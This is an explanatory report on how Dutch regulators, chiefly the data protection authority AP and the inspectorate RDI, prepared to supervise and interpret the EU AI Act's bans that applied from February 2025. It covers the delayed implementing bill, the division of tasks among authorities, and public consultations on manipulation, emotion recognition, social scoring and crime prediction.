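# How Dutch regulators prepared for the EU AI Act's bans of February 2025

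## What was banned, and what the Netherlands had to arrange by when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes heavier duties on riskier AI systems and bans a short list of uses whose risk the legislators considered unacceptable. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their regulators, and the act's rules on fines began to apply that day. For at least six months, companies and public bodies in the Netherlands therefore had to obey bans that no Dutch regulator could enforce under the act.

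In recital 179 of the act's preamble, quoted in the legal study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the legislators acknowledge that the bans take full effect only once governance and enforcement exist. They say they started the bans early anyway because the risks are grave and they wanted "to have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law".

### The eight bans

Article 5(1) of the act originally contained eight bans, under the letters (a) to (h). The German network regulator's overview, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, sets out the conditions of each. In plain terms:

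- (a) An AI system may not use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and lead them to a decision likely to cause significant harm, though lawful medical treatment and ordinary, lawful advertising fall outside the ban.
- (b) An AI system may not exploit vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm, with the same allowance for treatment and advertising.
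- (c) No one may use AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion; scoring with neither result falls outside the ban.
- (d) No one may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits, but AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.
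- (e) No one may use AI to build or enlarge a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras; this ban has no exception, although a search for particular persons is not "untargeted" scraping.
- (f) No one may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- (g) No one may use AI to sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, except when labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.
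- (h) The police and others acting in law enforcement may not use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, unless this is strictly necessary to find specific victims, prevent serious threats or trace suspects of certain serious crimes.

A country that wants to use the exceptions for the police must first adopt national legislation with detailed conditions, according to *Which AI Practices are Banned as of 2025?* (2024) on the Dutch government's Digital Government website.

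Each ban has several conditions, and a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them, so the bans are narrower than their titles suggest. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition breaks ban (f). A system that detects only fatigue does not, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The same camera could be used for either purpose, so a regulator has to know what the software infers. The European Commission's guidelines, which cover the conditions in much more detail, appeared on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply.

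The bans apply to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), a public request for examples and views on the first two bans. The consolidated text of the act's chapter on *Prohibited AI Practices* defines a provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer is a company, public body or other party that uses the system under its own authority, except a private person using it for non-professional purposes. If a Dutch school buys software that infers its pupils' emotions, the software company is the provider and the school is the deployer, and each separately breaks the ban. The school breaks it even if it bought the software years earlier, because Article 5 also covers systems that were on the market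 before February 2025, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", revised the act but left the eight bans and their starting date unchanged. It added two more bans, one on AI that produces realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent (point ba) and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material (point bb). Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

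### A rule that applies and a rule that a regulator can enforce

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds Dutch companies from the date it starts to apply, whether or not the Dutch parliament has acted. A directive would have required member states to write their own rules first. Courts can also apply a regulation directly, so anyone harmed by a banned system could go to a civil court from 2 February 2025. The AP warned in its request for views that a violation could lead to civil liability before any regulator had the power to fine. The Luxembourg data protection authority (CNPD) made the same point in *AI systems prohibited under the AI Act* and added that most of the banned systems would also conflict with existing privacy law.

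A regulator is in a different position, because the AI Act does not specify which Dutch body supervises the bans. It requires each member state to designate its authorities and, in Article 99(1), to lay down its own rules on penalties and other enforcement measures. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a public authority may impose a sanction only where a statute grants it that power, and inspectors who demand documents or enter premises also need a legal basis for their task. The implementing act, the Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening, is meant to supply all this. Without it, a Dutch regulator can study Article 5, explain it in public and tell a company that its product looks unlawful, but it cannot use the AI Act to demand the company's files, order the product off the market or impose a fine.

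This difference was easy to miss at the time. In August 2024 the Digital Government website told organisations to identify the banned systems they used and phase them out by February 2025, and warned that regulators could heavily fine those who were late. The advice was sound, but the page did not mention that the rules on fines would start only in August 2025.

Sources also differ on when enforcement became possible. The AP and *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, give 2 August 2025 as the date for sanctions. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) puts the start of the enforcement rules for the bans a year later, on 2 August 2026.

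The explanation probably lies in Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, which sets the start dates chapter by chapter. Chapters VII and XII, which KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) lists as governance and penalties, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Chapter IX, on market surveillance, contains the procedures by which regulators investigate AI systems and have them corrected. It is not among the early chapters, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. On this reading, the national arrangements were due by August 2025, and the whole enforcement system should have been working from August 2026. The enforcement gap in the Netherlands remained after both dates, and the implementing act was still a bill in late 2026.

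Other member states were late too. In May 2026 the Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities. The omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The Union did not postpone the bans, but a year after they began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no regulator that had announced an enforcement action.

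### The AP and the RDI

The two Dutch regulators that did most of the preparation came to it from different directions.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, mainly supervises how organisations handle personal data, and it can fine them under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Since January 2023 it has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI, for which it created a separate department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA). The AP described this work in a position paper, *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024). The DCA looks beyond personal data to discrimination, arbitrary treatment, lack of transparency, and manipulation and deception. It collects incidents, publishes a report on AI and algorithm risks in the Netherlands twice a year, and consults the public. It also works with other regulators in an "Algorithm and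 AI Chamber", which met ten times between May 2023 and October 2024.

Much of this overlaps with the subjects of Article 5, so the AP already had some relevant experience when the AI Act arrived. But the tasks in the position paper are to spot risks, put them on the agenda and bring regulators together. The DCA had no power to fine someone for using a manipulative AI system. Where the AP could already act, it did so as a privacy regulator, as when it fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

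The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), known until 2023 as Agentschap Telecom, is an inspectorate under the Ministry of Economic Affairs. It manages the use of radio frequencies, supervises telecom networks and their security, and checks whether radio equipment on the Dutch market meets European requirements. The AI Act takes many of its mechanisms from product law, so checking equipment gave the RDI relevant experience that the AP largely lacked. The RDI also chaired the working group in which Dutch regulators prepared for the act.

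The AP and the RDI jointly advised the ministries of Economic Affairs and of the Interior on how to organise supervision, in consultation with more than ten other regulators and inspectorates. By May 2024 they had proposed that the AP take the lead on the bans, but the decision was up to the government and parliament.

### What it takes to supervise a ban

Under the AI Act, "market surveillance authorities" investigate AI systems. The term comes from European product law, where such authorities check products already on sale, such as toys, machines or radios, but do not approve them in advance. They can ask for technical documents, inspect premises, test samples and, if necessary, order a manufacturer to repair or recall a product. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 describes these powers but leaves each member state to give them to a particular authority, which is another reason why a national law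 is necessary.

The model fits the bans imperfectly. A toy inspector deals mostly with manufacturers and shops, but a market surveillance authority for AI also has to deal with users, such as an employer who monitors staff or a municipality that scores residents. In these cases, the violation may lie in how they use the system rather than in the product as sold.

Some cases fall to the European Commission rather than a national authority. Its AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and the 2026 omnibus extended the Commission's role to AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If a Dutch regulator wants action against one of these systems, it has to ask the AI Office, which should say within four months whether it will use its powers.

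To supervise a ban, a country needs a regulator with powers, a workable interpretation of the ban, staff and money, and a way for people to complain. The act does not list these together, but supervision is likely to fail if any is missing.

Regulators need powers to enforce the bans because no one can tell from the outside whether the call centre's software infers anger or merely measures how loudly people speak. A regulator has to be able to demand the documentation and stop the practice if the documentation shows that it is banned. It must also be clear which regulator handles the case, or companies and victims will be sent from one office to another.

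The bans need a workable interpretation because they rely on terms such as "significant harm" and "materially distorting" behaviour. Companies must be able to work out in advance whether a product is lawful, and regulators must be able to defend their decisions in court. The AP considered it the regulators' own task to explain how they would apply the bans in supervision, and it made that task a priority in the autumn of 2024.

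Regulators need staff and money before their powers take effect, since a regulator that starts recruiting on the day its mandate begins will not investigate much in its first year. The act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources. In its position paper, the AP asked for enough budget and personnel for all the regulators involved to start on time, and complained that its existing funding was already far behind the pace of digitalisation in the Netherlands. The complaint is weak evidence of an actual shortage, because a regulator has an interest in asking for more money.

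Complaints matter because many banned practices are hard to see. An employee may notice a webcam without knowing what the software does with the images, and regulators will rarely find such a case unless employees report it. The act gives anyone the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. This right is in Chapter IX, so it applies only from August 2026, and people can use it only if such an authority exists.

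Of these requirements, only the regulators' powers strictly had to wait for an act of parliament. While the bill was still being prepared, the regulators could start interpreting the bans and setting up a place to report suspected violations, and the government could fund new staff. The late implementing act therefore explains why no Dutch regulator could impose a fine under the AI Act, but it would not excuse a lack of preparation on the other points.

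## Choosing the regulator for the bans

The government had asked the AP and the RDI how to organise supervision of the AI Act. They replied in three letters to the ministers, dated 7 November 2023, 16 May 2024 and 7 November 2024. The last letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), has the two earlier ones attached.

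Other regulators did much of the work. In a series of workshops, they went through the fields the act covers and wrote down who could supervise each one. The Inspectieraad, in which the national inspectorates consult each other, and the Algorithm and AI Chamber then approved every letter before it went out. Their approval matters because the AP co-wrote advice to give most of the new work to the AP itself.

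### What the regulators settled, and when

The AP and the RDI wrote little about the bans in their letter of November 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the act. They observed that the bans cut across sectors, so no sectoral regulator was the obvious choice, and they postponed the question. They set out the options for "high-risk" AI, which the act permits under strict conditions in eight areas such as education, work, public benefits and policing. Ministers could assign each area to the nearest sectoral regulator or to one broad authority that would draw on the sectoral regulators' knowledge. The letter also contained a division of labour that has changed little since. The RDI would coordinate product supervision and build up technical expertise, and the AP would coordinate supervision where fundamental rights are at stake.

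By May 2024 the text of the act was practically final, and the regulators recommended the AP for all eight bans and for most of the high-risk areas. They considered the bans especially urgent because these would apply so soon. They also warned that the AP had never been a market surveillance authority and would have to prepare for the role.

In a letter of November 2024, the regulators added one exception. The AFM would supervise the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities for financial institutions. Six months earlier the regulators had called this possible, but the AFM and the Ministry of Finance first wanted to examine how the bans overlapped with existing prohibitions in financial law. The rest of the letter dealt mostly with products, transparency and cooperation. The regulators had still not worked out how many people they would need, who would handle incident reports,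 or how they would settle disagreements with each other.

### One authority or several

The case for sectoral regulators is that they know their field. The Education Inspectorate sees how schools use software, and the Labour Inspectorate sees what employers do with it. The AP and RDI accepted that these inspectorates are well placed to see the risks that arise when organisations use AI. Schools and employers already know their inspectorates, too.

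The regulators nevertheless rejected this option for most areas, mainly because the AI Act covers the whole chain from developer to user. If a company sold emotion recognition software to schools and call centres, the Education Inspectorate would supervise the schools but not the company, and the Labour Inspectorate would come across the same software in the call centres. To stop the sale, each would need a wider mandate, powers from product law and its own AI specialists. Each would also have to judge risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment, not only the risks in its own field. Giving the task to a single authority would mean building all this only once. The inspectorates agreed, although they also had a reason to avoid an expensive new task.

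Another argument for the AP was that five of the banned practices (emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, real-time identification, face scraping and crime prediction) are closely related to high-risk uses it would supervise anyway. The act bans emotion recognition at work, for example, but treats it as high-risk in most other places. The regulator supervising the permitted use has to know exactly where the ban begins, so it makes sense to give it the ban as well.

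The regulators had weaker reasons for recommending the AP for the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring. They pointed to its coordinating role, to the link with privacy and surveillance, and to efficiency, since the AP would already oversee the other bans. But manipulation does not always involve personal data, and the Autoriteit Consument en Markt (ACM), the consumer and competition authority, can already act against companies that use algorithms to mislead consumers. The ACM would have been a reasonable choice for the ban on manipulation, much as the AFM was for the financial sector. Instead, the regulators recommended that the AP and the ACM coordinate their strategies closely.

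With the AFM's exception included, the proposal looked like this:

| Ban | Proposed authority | Regulators to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (a), exploiting vulnerabilities (b) | AP, but AFM for financial institutions | ACM |
| Social scoring (c) | AP | ACM |
| Crime prediction (d), real-time identification (h) | AP | Justice and Security Inspectorate |
| Face scraping (e), emotion recognition (f), biometric categorisation (g) | AP | None named |

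The regulators named no partner for emotion recognition, which is odd because that ban applies only at work and in education, and the Netherlands has an inspectorate for each. In November 2024 they partly made up for this by including both inspectorates in a general list of bodies that the authorities for the bans should cooperate with.

The regulators used an example of a high-risk system to show why cooperation is needed. In their example, nearly all secondary schools use the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to be possibly discriminatory. The market surveillance authority can have the producer recall it, but the schools then lose their means of assessment, so the authority has to work out the intervention with the Education Inspectorate. The inspectorate is not part of the formal market surveillance system, and the existing rules probably offer only a limited basis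 for sharing information with it. The regulators therefore asked for a statutory basis for exchanging information and making cooperation agreements.

### From the advice to the cabinet's decision

The regulators ended their November 2024 letter by asking the ministers to give priority to designating the market surveillance authorities, in particular for the bans, which were then less than three months away. They also asked them to prioritize identifying the authorities that protect fundamental rights and creating the legal basis for cooperation.

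The cabinet published the list of fundamental rights authorities that same autumn, which was relatively easy because the bodies on it already had their powers. Designating a regulator for the bans required an act of parliament, and none had been passed by the August 2025 deadline. In September 2025 the government promised to tell parliament once it had decided. It decided on 20 April 2026, more than 17 months after the regulators had asked for priority.

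In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), the cabinet wrote that it had chosen to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the implementing act would probably be late as a result. It added that the EU was likely to postpone some of the AI Act's dates anyway. That would not help with the bans, which had applied since February 2025.

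The cabinet proposed ten market surveillance authorities. Five inspectorates would supervise AI in the products they already check, and two of them, the RDI and the transport inspectorate, would also cover critical infrastructure. The AFM and the central bank would supervise financial services. Two judicial officials would supervise the courts' own AI, a task the regulators had wanted to give to the AP. The AP would supervise most of the rest, including the bans, with the exception for the AFM that the regulators had recommended.

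The long deliberation changed almost nothing for the bans. They had to wait for a regulator because the cabinet put everything, including the rules for toys, lifts and courts, into one bill. A short bill on the bans alone would also have needed advice from the Council of State and approval by both houses of parliament, but the ministries could probably have started on it in late 2024.

The draft bill, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would let the authorities that enforce the bans impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum for banned practices of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Inspectors could use a false identity to gain access to an AI system, which may be the best way to see a manipulative chatbot's responses to users. With a judge's permission, they could enter a home or, if nothing else removes a serious risk, order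 someone to take down online content. The draft covers the AI Act's whole chapter on banned practices, so it would probably also cover the two bans that the EU added in 2026.

The RDI would not supervise any of the bans, but it would be the central contact point for the European Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with questions about supervision. Together with the AP, it would also coordinate the other authorities and help them build expertise. The draft bill gives these tasks to the Minister of Economic Affairs, presumably because the RDI is part of that ministry.

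### A separate AI branch within the AP

In May 2024, the AP wrote that supervision based on product safety law works differently from privacy supervision, and that it wanted to give the new task a recognisable place of its own. It also needed to keep apart its two future roles under the AI Act, as a market surveillance authority and as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

The cabinet wants to put the separation into law. Under the draft bill, one member of the AP's board, other than the chair, is responsible for the AI Act. The AP cannot take a decision under the act unless that member votes for it. The staff who work on the AI Act must be separate from those who work on privacy, although both can use the same support services.

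This should prevent AI supervision from becoming secondary to privacy supervision. It also gives one person a veto over every fine that the AP wants to impose for a banned practice. Many cases will concern both branches. For example, software that infers employees' emotions from their faces also processes personal data, so the AP could investigate it under the GDPR as well as the AI Act. The draft leaves the AP to decide how the two branches handle such cases.

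### Whether the central bank has a role

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the AFM supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Both had expected to supervise AI in financial services, as they wrote in *De impact van AI op de financiële sector en het toezicht*.

The cabinet's letter and the draft bill differ on which regulators would enforce the bans. In the letter, the AFM is the only financial regulator with a role, and only for points (a) and (b). Article 2.2 of the draft bill would make the AP, the AFM and DNB market surveillance authorities for the bans, and Article 3.7 would allow all three to impose fines. The minister would then have to issue a regulation limiting each authority to certain categories of companies and other parties, which would determine the extent of DNB's role.

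On 11 June 2026, the AFM set out how it understood the division of supervision in *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), its assessment of whether it could carry out the bill. It expected to supervise the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and crime prediction in the financial sector, and to share responsibility with DNB for certain forms of profiling, risk assessment and crime prediction. According to the cabinet's letter, however, social scoring and crime prediction belong to the AP. If a bank used AI to predict which customers will commit fraud, the AP would handle the case under the cabinet's division, while DNB or the AFM would handle it under the AFM's.

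The AFM also objected to how the draft divides the work between the AFM and DNB. Two lenders could fall under different regulators for the same rule merely because one has a licence from the AFM and the other from DNB. The AFM would rather have both regulators supervise the bans, with the AFM looking at conduct and DNB at financial soundness. The AFM has an interest in a larger role, but the banks' association, the NVB, also asked the government to spell out the roles of the two regulators.

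The AFM also objected that the draft contains no rules on publishing warnings and sanctions, so the AFM would be unable to warn the public about a firm that breaks a ban. Overall, it considered the bill workable if the government met certain conditions.

### Parliament's questions

Five parties in the lower house responded to the cabinet's letter with written questions, which the committee on digital affairs (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken) collected in *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). That document does not include the government's answers, but the draft bill and the letter settle some of the questions.

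Most parties worried that supervision would be fragmented. The conservative-liberal VVD complained that the cabinet had explained how it would spread supervision over ten authorities but not why. The Christian Democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which authority to approach. The right-wing JA21 wanted to know who would lead when responsibilities overlapped, and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination.

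These objections apply less to the bans than to high-risk AI, because the AP would supervise nearly all the bans. To deal with overlapping responsibilities, the draft requires the market surveillance authorities to conclude a cooperation protocol and to interpret the act's terms as uniformly as possible. But it does not allow the AP or the RDI to overrule another authority, and it has no procedure for settling disputes. The protocol requirement also does not cover regulators without a formal role under the act, such as the ACM and the Education Inspectorate. The minister can allow these bodies to exchange information with the market surveillance authorities, but the regulators had also asked for a legal basis for cooperation agreements with such bodies.

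The left-wing PRO asked where the cabinet had departed from the regulators' advice. It also asked who could act against Meta, which it accused of untargeted scraping of facial images. The example is doubtful, because the article PRO cited was about Meta scraping users' photos and posts for its AI, while the ban covers only scraping for facial recognition databases. If Meta did break the ban, the bill would make the AP the Dutch authority, but the European Commission would handle the case if the AI were part of a very large online platform.

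The CDA and PRO doubted whether the AP could handle so many new tasks on top of its existing ones. Several parties also asked about the delay, and the VVD asked whether the Commission might start infringement proceedings against the Netherlands. The cabinet did not answer the VVD's question in its letter.

### The bill's timetable

The public consultation on the draft opened in April 2026 and lasted six weeks. Laws that implement EU rules do not require a consultation, but the ministry wanted one because of the public interest in AI, according to a note by its Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering. It probably caused little delay, since the regulators carried out their compulsory feasibility tests during the same period.

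After that, the ministry planned to bring a revised bill before the cabinet around the summer of 2026 and then ask the Council of State for advice. Both houses of parliament would then have to approve it. The bill was not yet law by December 2026, and it is unclear how far it had progressed. A lack of funding could delay it further, because the cabinet intends to submit the bill to parliament only once it has found full funding, and in April the future authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost.

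## Working out what the bans mean

The AP started interpreting the bans before the cabinet had chosen a regulator. It did so through calls for input, in which its algorithm department, the DCA, split a ban into parts and asked companies, public bodies and citizens about each one. The first call appeared on 27 September 2024, four months before the bans began to apply.

### How the calls worked

In its first call, the AP listed the criteria that a system must meet to fall under a ban, briefly explained each one, and asked questions. People could reply by email, skip questions or raise other points. The AP said it would publish a summary of the replies with its own assessment, and could use the replies when it later explained how regulators would apply the ban. It would describe respondents only in general terms, such as "a developer of AI systems", unless they wanted to be named. It also planned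 to share what it learned with other European regulators, because the European Commission might write guidelines with them.

No law had yet made the AP the regulator for the bans, so it relied on its existing coordinating role. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023) traces this role to the coalition agreement. The role let the AP ask questions and publish an opinion, but nobody had to answer, and its reading of a ban was not binding. Because the first two bans overlap with other EU laws, the AP also consulted the regulators that enforce those laws before it published the call.

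Three more calls on the bans followed. The call on emotion recognition at work and in education ran from 31 October to 17 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on use of AI systems for emotion recognition in the workplace*. The AP opened the call on social scoring in December 2024. The call on crime prediction opened on 20 February 2025, with replies due by 3 April, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Call for input* (2025).

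The four calls covered five of the eight original bans. They left out face scraping, biometric categorisation and real-time identification by the police, although the AP had announced that it would ask about these too. The omission probably matters least for face scraping, since that ban has no exceptions and the AP already knew the practice from its Clearview AI case.

### The criteria for manipulation and exploitation

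The first call, DCA-2024-01, covered the bans on manipulation (a) and on exploiting vulnerabilities (b). The AP set out six criteria and asked fourteen questions.

The two bans on manipulative and exploitative AI apply only to practices based on AI. The act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bans add to European consumer law, which already prohibits many misleading commercial practices, whether or not a company uses AI for them. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) asked for examples of AI systems that manipulate, mislead or exploit people, and of systems that respondents found hard to classify.

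Ban (a) applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques or purposely manipulative or deceptive ones. Subliminal techniques include sounds and images that people cannot perceive. A manipulative technique can count even if people notice it, as long as they cannot resist it. Ban (b) applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability. The AP gave extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of the social or economic situations that count, and it asked whether the ban might wrongly leave some cases out.

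For either ban to apply, the system must also materially distort people's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. It can affect a group, or people other than those whose behaviour the system distorts. If the behaviour changes because of something outside the system that the company could not influence, the AP would assume that the company did not intend the distortion.

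The AP mostly followed the act and its preamble closely. The main term it interpreted for itself was "distort". For ban (a), the act requires that a system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The legislators did not explain what distortion means for ban (b), and the AP assumed that the threshold is lower because the system takes advantage of people who are already vulnerable.

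The wording of the act supports this, since ban (b) leaves out the condition about informed decisions. However, the AP did not say how much lower the threshold for distortion is. The threshold for harm is not lowered with it, so a system that easily influences children but does them little harm would still be lawful under ban (b).

### An example: a gambling app

Suppose a gambling app uses a model to decide which players receive a free bet, and when. The model is trained on deposits, failed payments and playing times. Players in debt respond best late at night, just after a loss, so the model learns to send them most of the free bets at that moment, even though nobody at the company instructed it to target people in debt.

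The model is an AI system because it infers from data whom to approach. If an employee had instead written a fixed rule to send every player a free bet on Fridays, the rule would probably not count as AI, and neither ban would apply.

Ban (a) is hard to apply here. Players can see and understand the offer, so it is not subliminal, and a free bet with clear conditions is not deceptive. The ban would be easier to apply if the app showed false odds or a fake countdown.

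Ban (b) looks more promising. Debt can count as a specific economic situation, although a player with a good salary and some credit card debt is far from the extreme poverty in the AP's example. The company would argue that its players decide for themselves. Under the AP's reading, the regulator might not have to show that the players could no longer make an informed decision, and it might be enough that players in debt who received the offers deposited much more than similar players who did not. The company's lack of intent would not be a defence, because the effect is sufficient.

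The regulator would still have to show significant harm. A loss of €20 a month is probably too little, while a loss that leaves a player unable to pay the rent is probably enough. The regulator could also count harm to the player's family. The company could reply that bonuses are ordinary advertising, which, according to the act's preamble, the ban does not cover if it is lawful. Whether the bonuses are lawful depends on gambling and consumer law, so the regulator enforcing the ban would need to consult the regulators in those fields.

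On this reading, the app probably breaks ban (b) if the losses are large. But no one could establish that without the company's data on who received the offers, and much depends on where the regulator sets the thresholds for distortion and harm.

### What respondents found unclear

Respondents to the first call had trouble with the same thresholds. The AP published its summary of the responses on 18 December 2024, a month after the call closed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced next steps on Guidance on Manipulative, Deceptive and Exploitative AI systems*, respondents found "significant harm", "material distortion" and the difference between individual and group harm unclear. They were also concerned about generative AI and dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Some of what the bans covered overlapped with the GDPR and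 the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The AP's next step was to work with EU authorities on guidelines that would clarify the terms. Six weeks before the bans took effect, it had a useful list of problems, but companies were still waiting for guidance.

The AP interpreted the ban in more detail in its call on emotion recognition. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, it linked emotion recognition to biometric data, such as faces and voices. It also considered merely detecting a visible expression or gesture to be allowed. A camera that registers a smile would therefore be lawful, but software that concludes from the smile that an employee is happy would not. The text of ban (f) does not mention biometric data, although the act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. Without the link to biometric data, an employer who used AI to look for frustration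 in the wording of employees' emails could also break the ban.

The AP published its summary of the replies in February 2025. *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) reports that respondents wanted clearer definitions of emotions, intentions and physical states. They did not know, for example, whether an employer may use facial analysis to detect fatigue or stress. They were also confused by the term "biometric data", which the AI Act and the GDPR define differently.

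Werner adds that respondents found the Commission's guidelines too vague. That is unlikely, since the call closed on 17 December and the guidelines came out only in February. The criticism may have been the AP's own, or the claim may be a mistake.

Civil society groups published several of their replies, but the views of business are known mainly from the summaries. According to Werner, some respondents saw benefits in monitoring stress or adapting lessons to pupils. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, argued that emotion recognition is harmful and does not work well. Amnesty International (2024) and eight other organisations wanted a ban in every context where human rights are at stake, including migration, border control and the fight against crime. The AP could not have granted this, because a regulator can only interpret the limits of Article 5.

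### Whether risk profiling is social scoring

The dispute with the greatest consequences for the Dutch government concerned ban (c), on social scoring. Dutch public bodies have long used risk profiles to decide whom to check for fraud, and several of these profiles turned out to discriminate. In *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom* (2025), the two organizations and the Dutch human rights lawyers' committee NJCM argue that such profiling should fall under the ban. A risk profile estimates how likely someone is to break a rule, without any concrete suspicion. The groups consider this a judgment of the person's trustworthiness and therefore a social score.

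They objected to the AP's repeated request for "imaginary" examples, because the Netherlands had plenty of real ones. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to look for incorrect childcare benefit claims, and being a single mother was one of its criteria. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to choose students for home visits to check whether they lived away from their parents. Its criteria included the type of education and the distance to the parents' home. A third system, SyRI, combined data on debts, household composition, and water and electricity use.

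SyRI fits the ban best because it used data from an unrelated context, people's water use, to check whether they were entitled to benefits. The groups argued that public bodies take data out of context whenever they combine it from different fields to look for fraud.

But their general claim is too broad. If the tax authority selects returns for inspection because the figures do not add up, it uses the data in the context for which it collected them, and an extra check is not obviously disproportionate. The groups partly recognised this elsewhere in their reply, where they wrote that profiling is banned if the other conditions of Article 5 are also met.

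DUO's profile raises a more basic problem, because it consisted of fixed rules. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so one of the best-known Dutch cases of a discriminatory algorithm might not involve AI. The groups asked the AP to interpret "AI system" broadly. They also pointed out that discrimination is illegal whatever the technology, and warned that attention to the AI Act could distract regulators from simpler algorithms. Relying on discrimination law seems sounder than stretching the definition of AI.

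The groups also wanted the organisation that uses a system to have to prove that it is lawful. That would help people who cannot see how an algorithm scored them, but it would be difficult to reconcile with fines, because the regulator normally has to prove a violation before imposing one.

Critics of social scoring wanted different things from the AP. In its reply, the European branch of CAIDP, an AI and digital policy organisation, asked for concrete criteria and called the distinction between known, inferred and predicted characteristics ambiguous. The Amnesty group thought the distinction had no legal consequences and that the legislators had kept the wording broad on purpose. Concrete criteria would help companies comply, but they would also make it easier to design a system that falls just outside them.

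The AP published its summary of the replies in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that respondents included public bodies, companies, industry organisations and researchers. They warned that transparency does not prevent unfair outcomes, because people rely too much on scores, and they called for independent audits and a way to challenge a score. PPC Land is a marketing news site and gets the ban's starting date wrong, so its account may be unreliable. If it is accurate, much of the feedback was about making scoring fairer. Such feedback does little to settle which systems are banned, since an audit does not make a banned system lawful.

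A similar dispute arose over ban (d), on predicting crime. *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2 April 2025) argued that risk profiling in the fight against crime falls under this ban. Much depends on the word "solely" in the ban. If the police add one verifiable fact about a suspect to a personality profile, it is debatable whether the prediction still rests solely on the profile.

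### The Commission's guidelines

Under Article 96(1) of the act, the European Commission must write guidelines on the bans. It held its own consultation and, much as the AP was doing, asked for concrete examples of AI systems and for problems with the rules. A reply, Rijksoverheid's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), appeared on the Dutch government's website on 11 December 2024.

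heise online's *AI Act in practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 were meant to guide national regulators as well as companies. By then, the AP could have passed on the replies to its first two calls, but it had not yet asked anyone about crime prediction. It published its summary on emotion recognition more than two weeks after the guidelines came out.

The guidelines answered some of the questions that respondents had put to the AP. An employer may detect fatigue and pain, but general monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify for the medical exception. Inferring emotions from written text alone is not emotion recognition, because text is not biometric data. Even temporary heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, which would strengthen the case against the gambling app.

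The Commission's position on risk profiling fell between that of the Amnesty group and that of a government that wants to keep its profiles. Under its guidelines, a welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud from relevant data that it has lawfully collected, but not from unrelated characteristics such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. The guidelines generally exclude predictions about places, such as neighbourhoods with many burglaries, from ban (d) because these predictions do not assess individuals.

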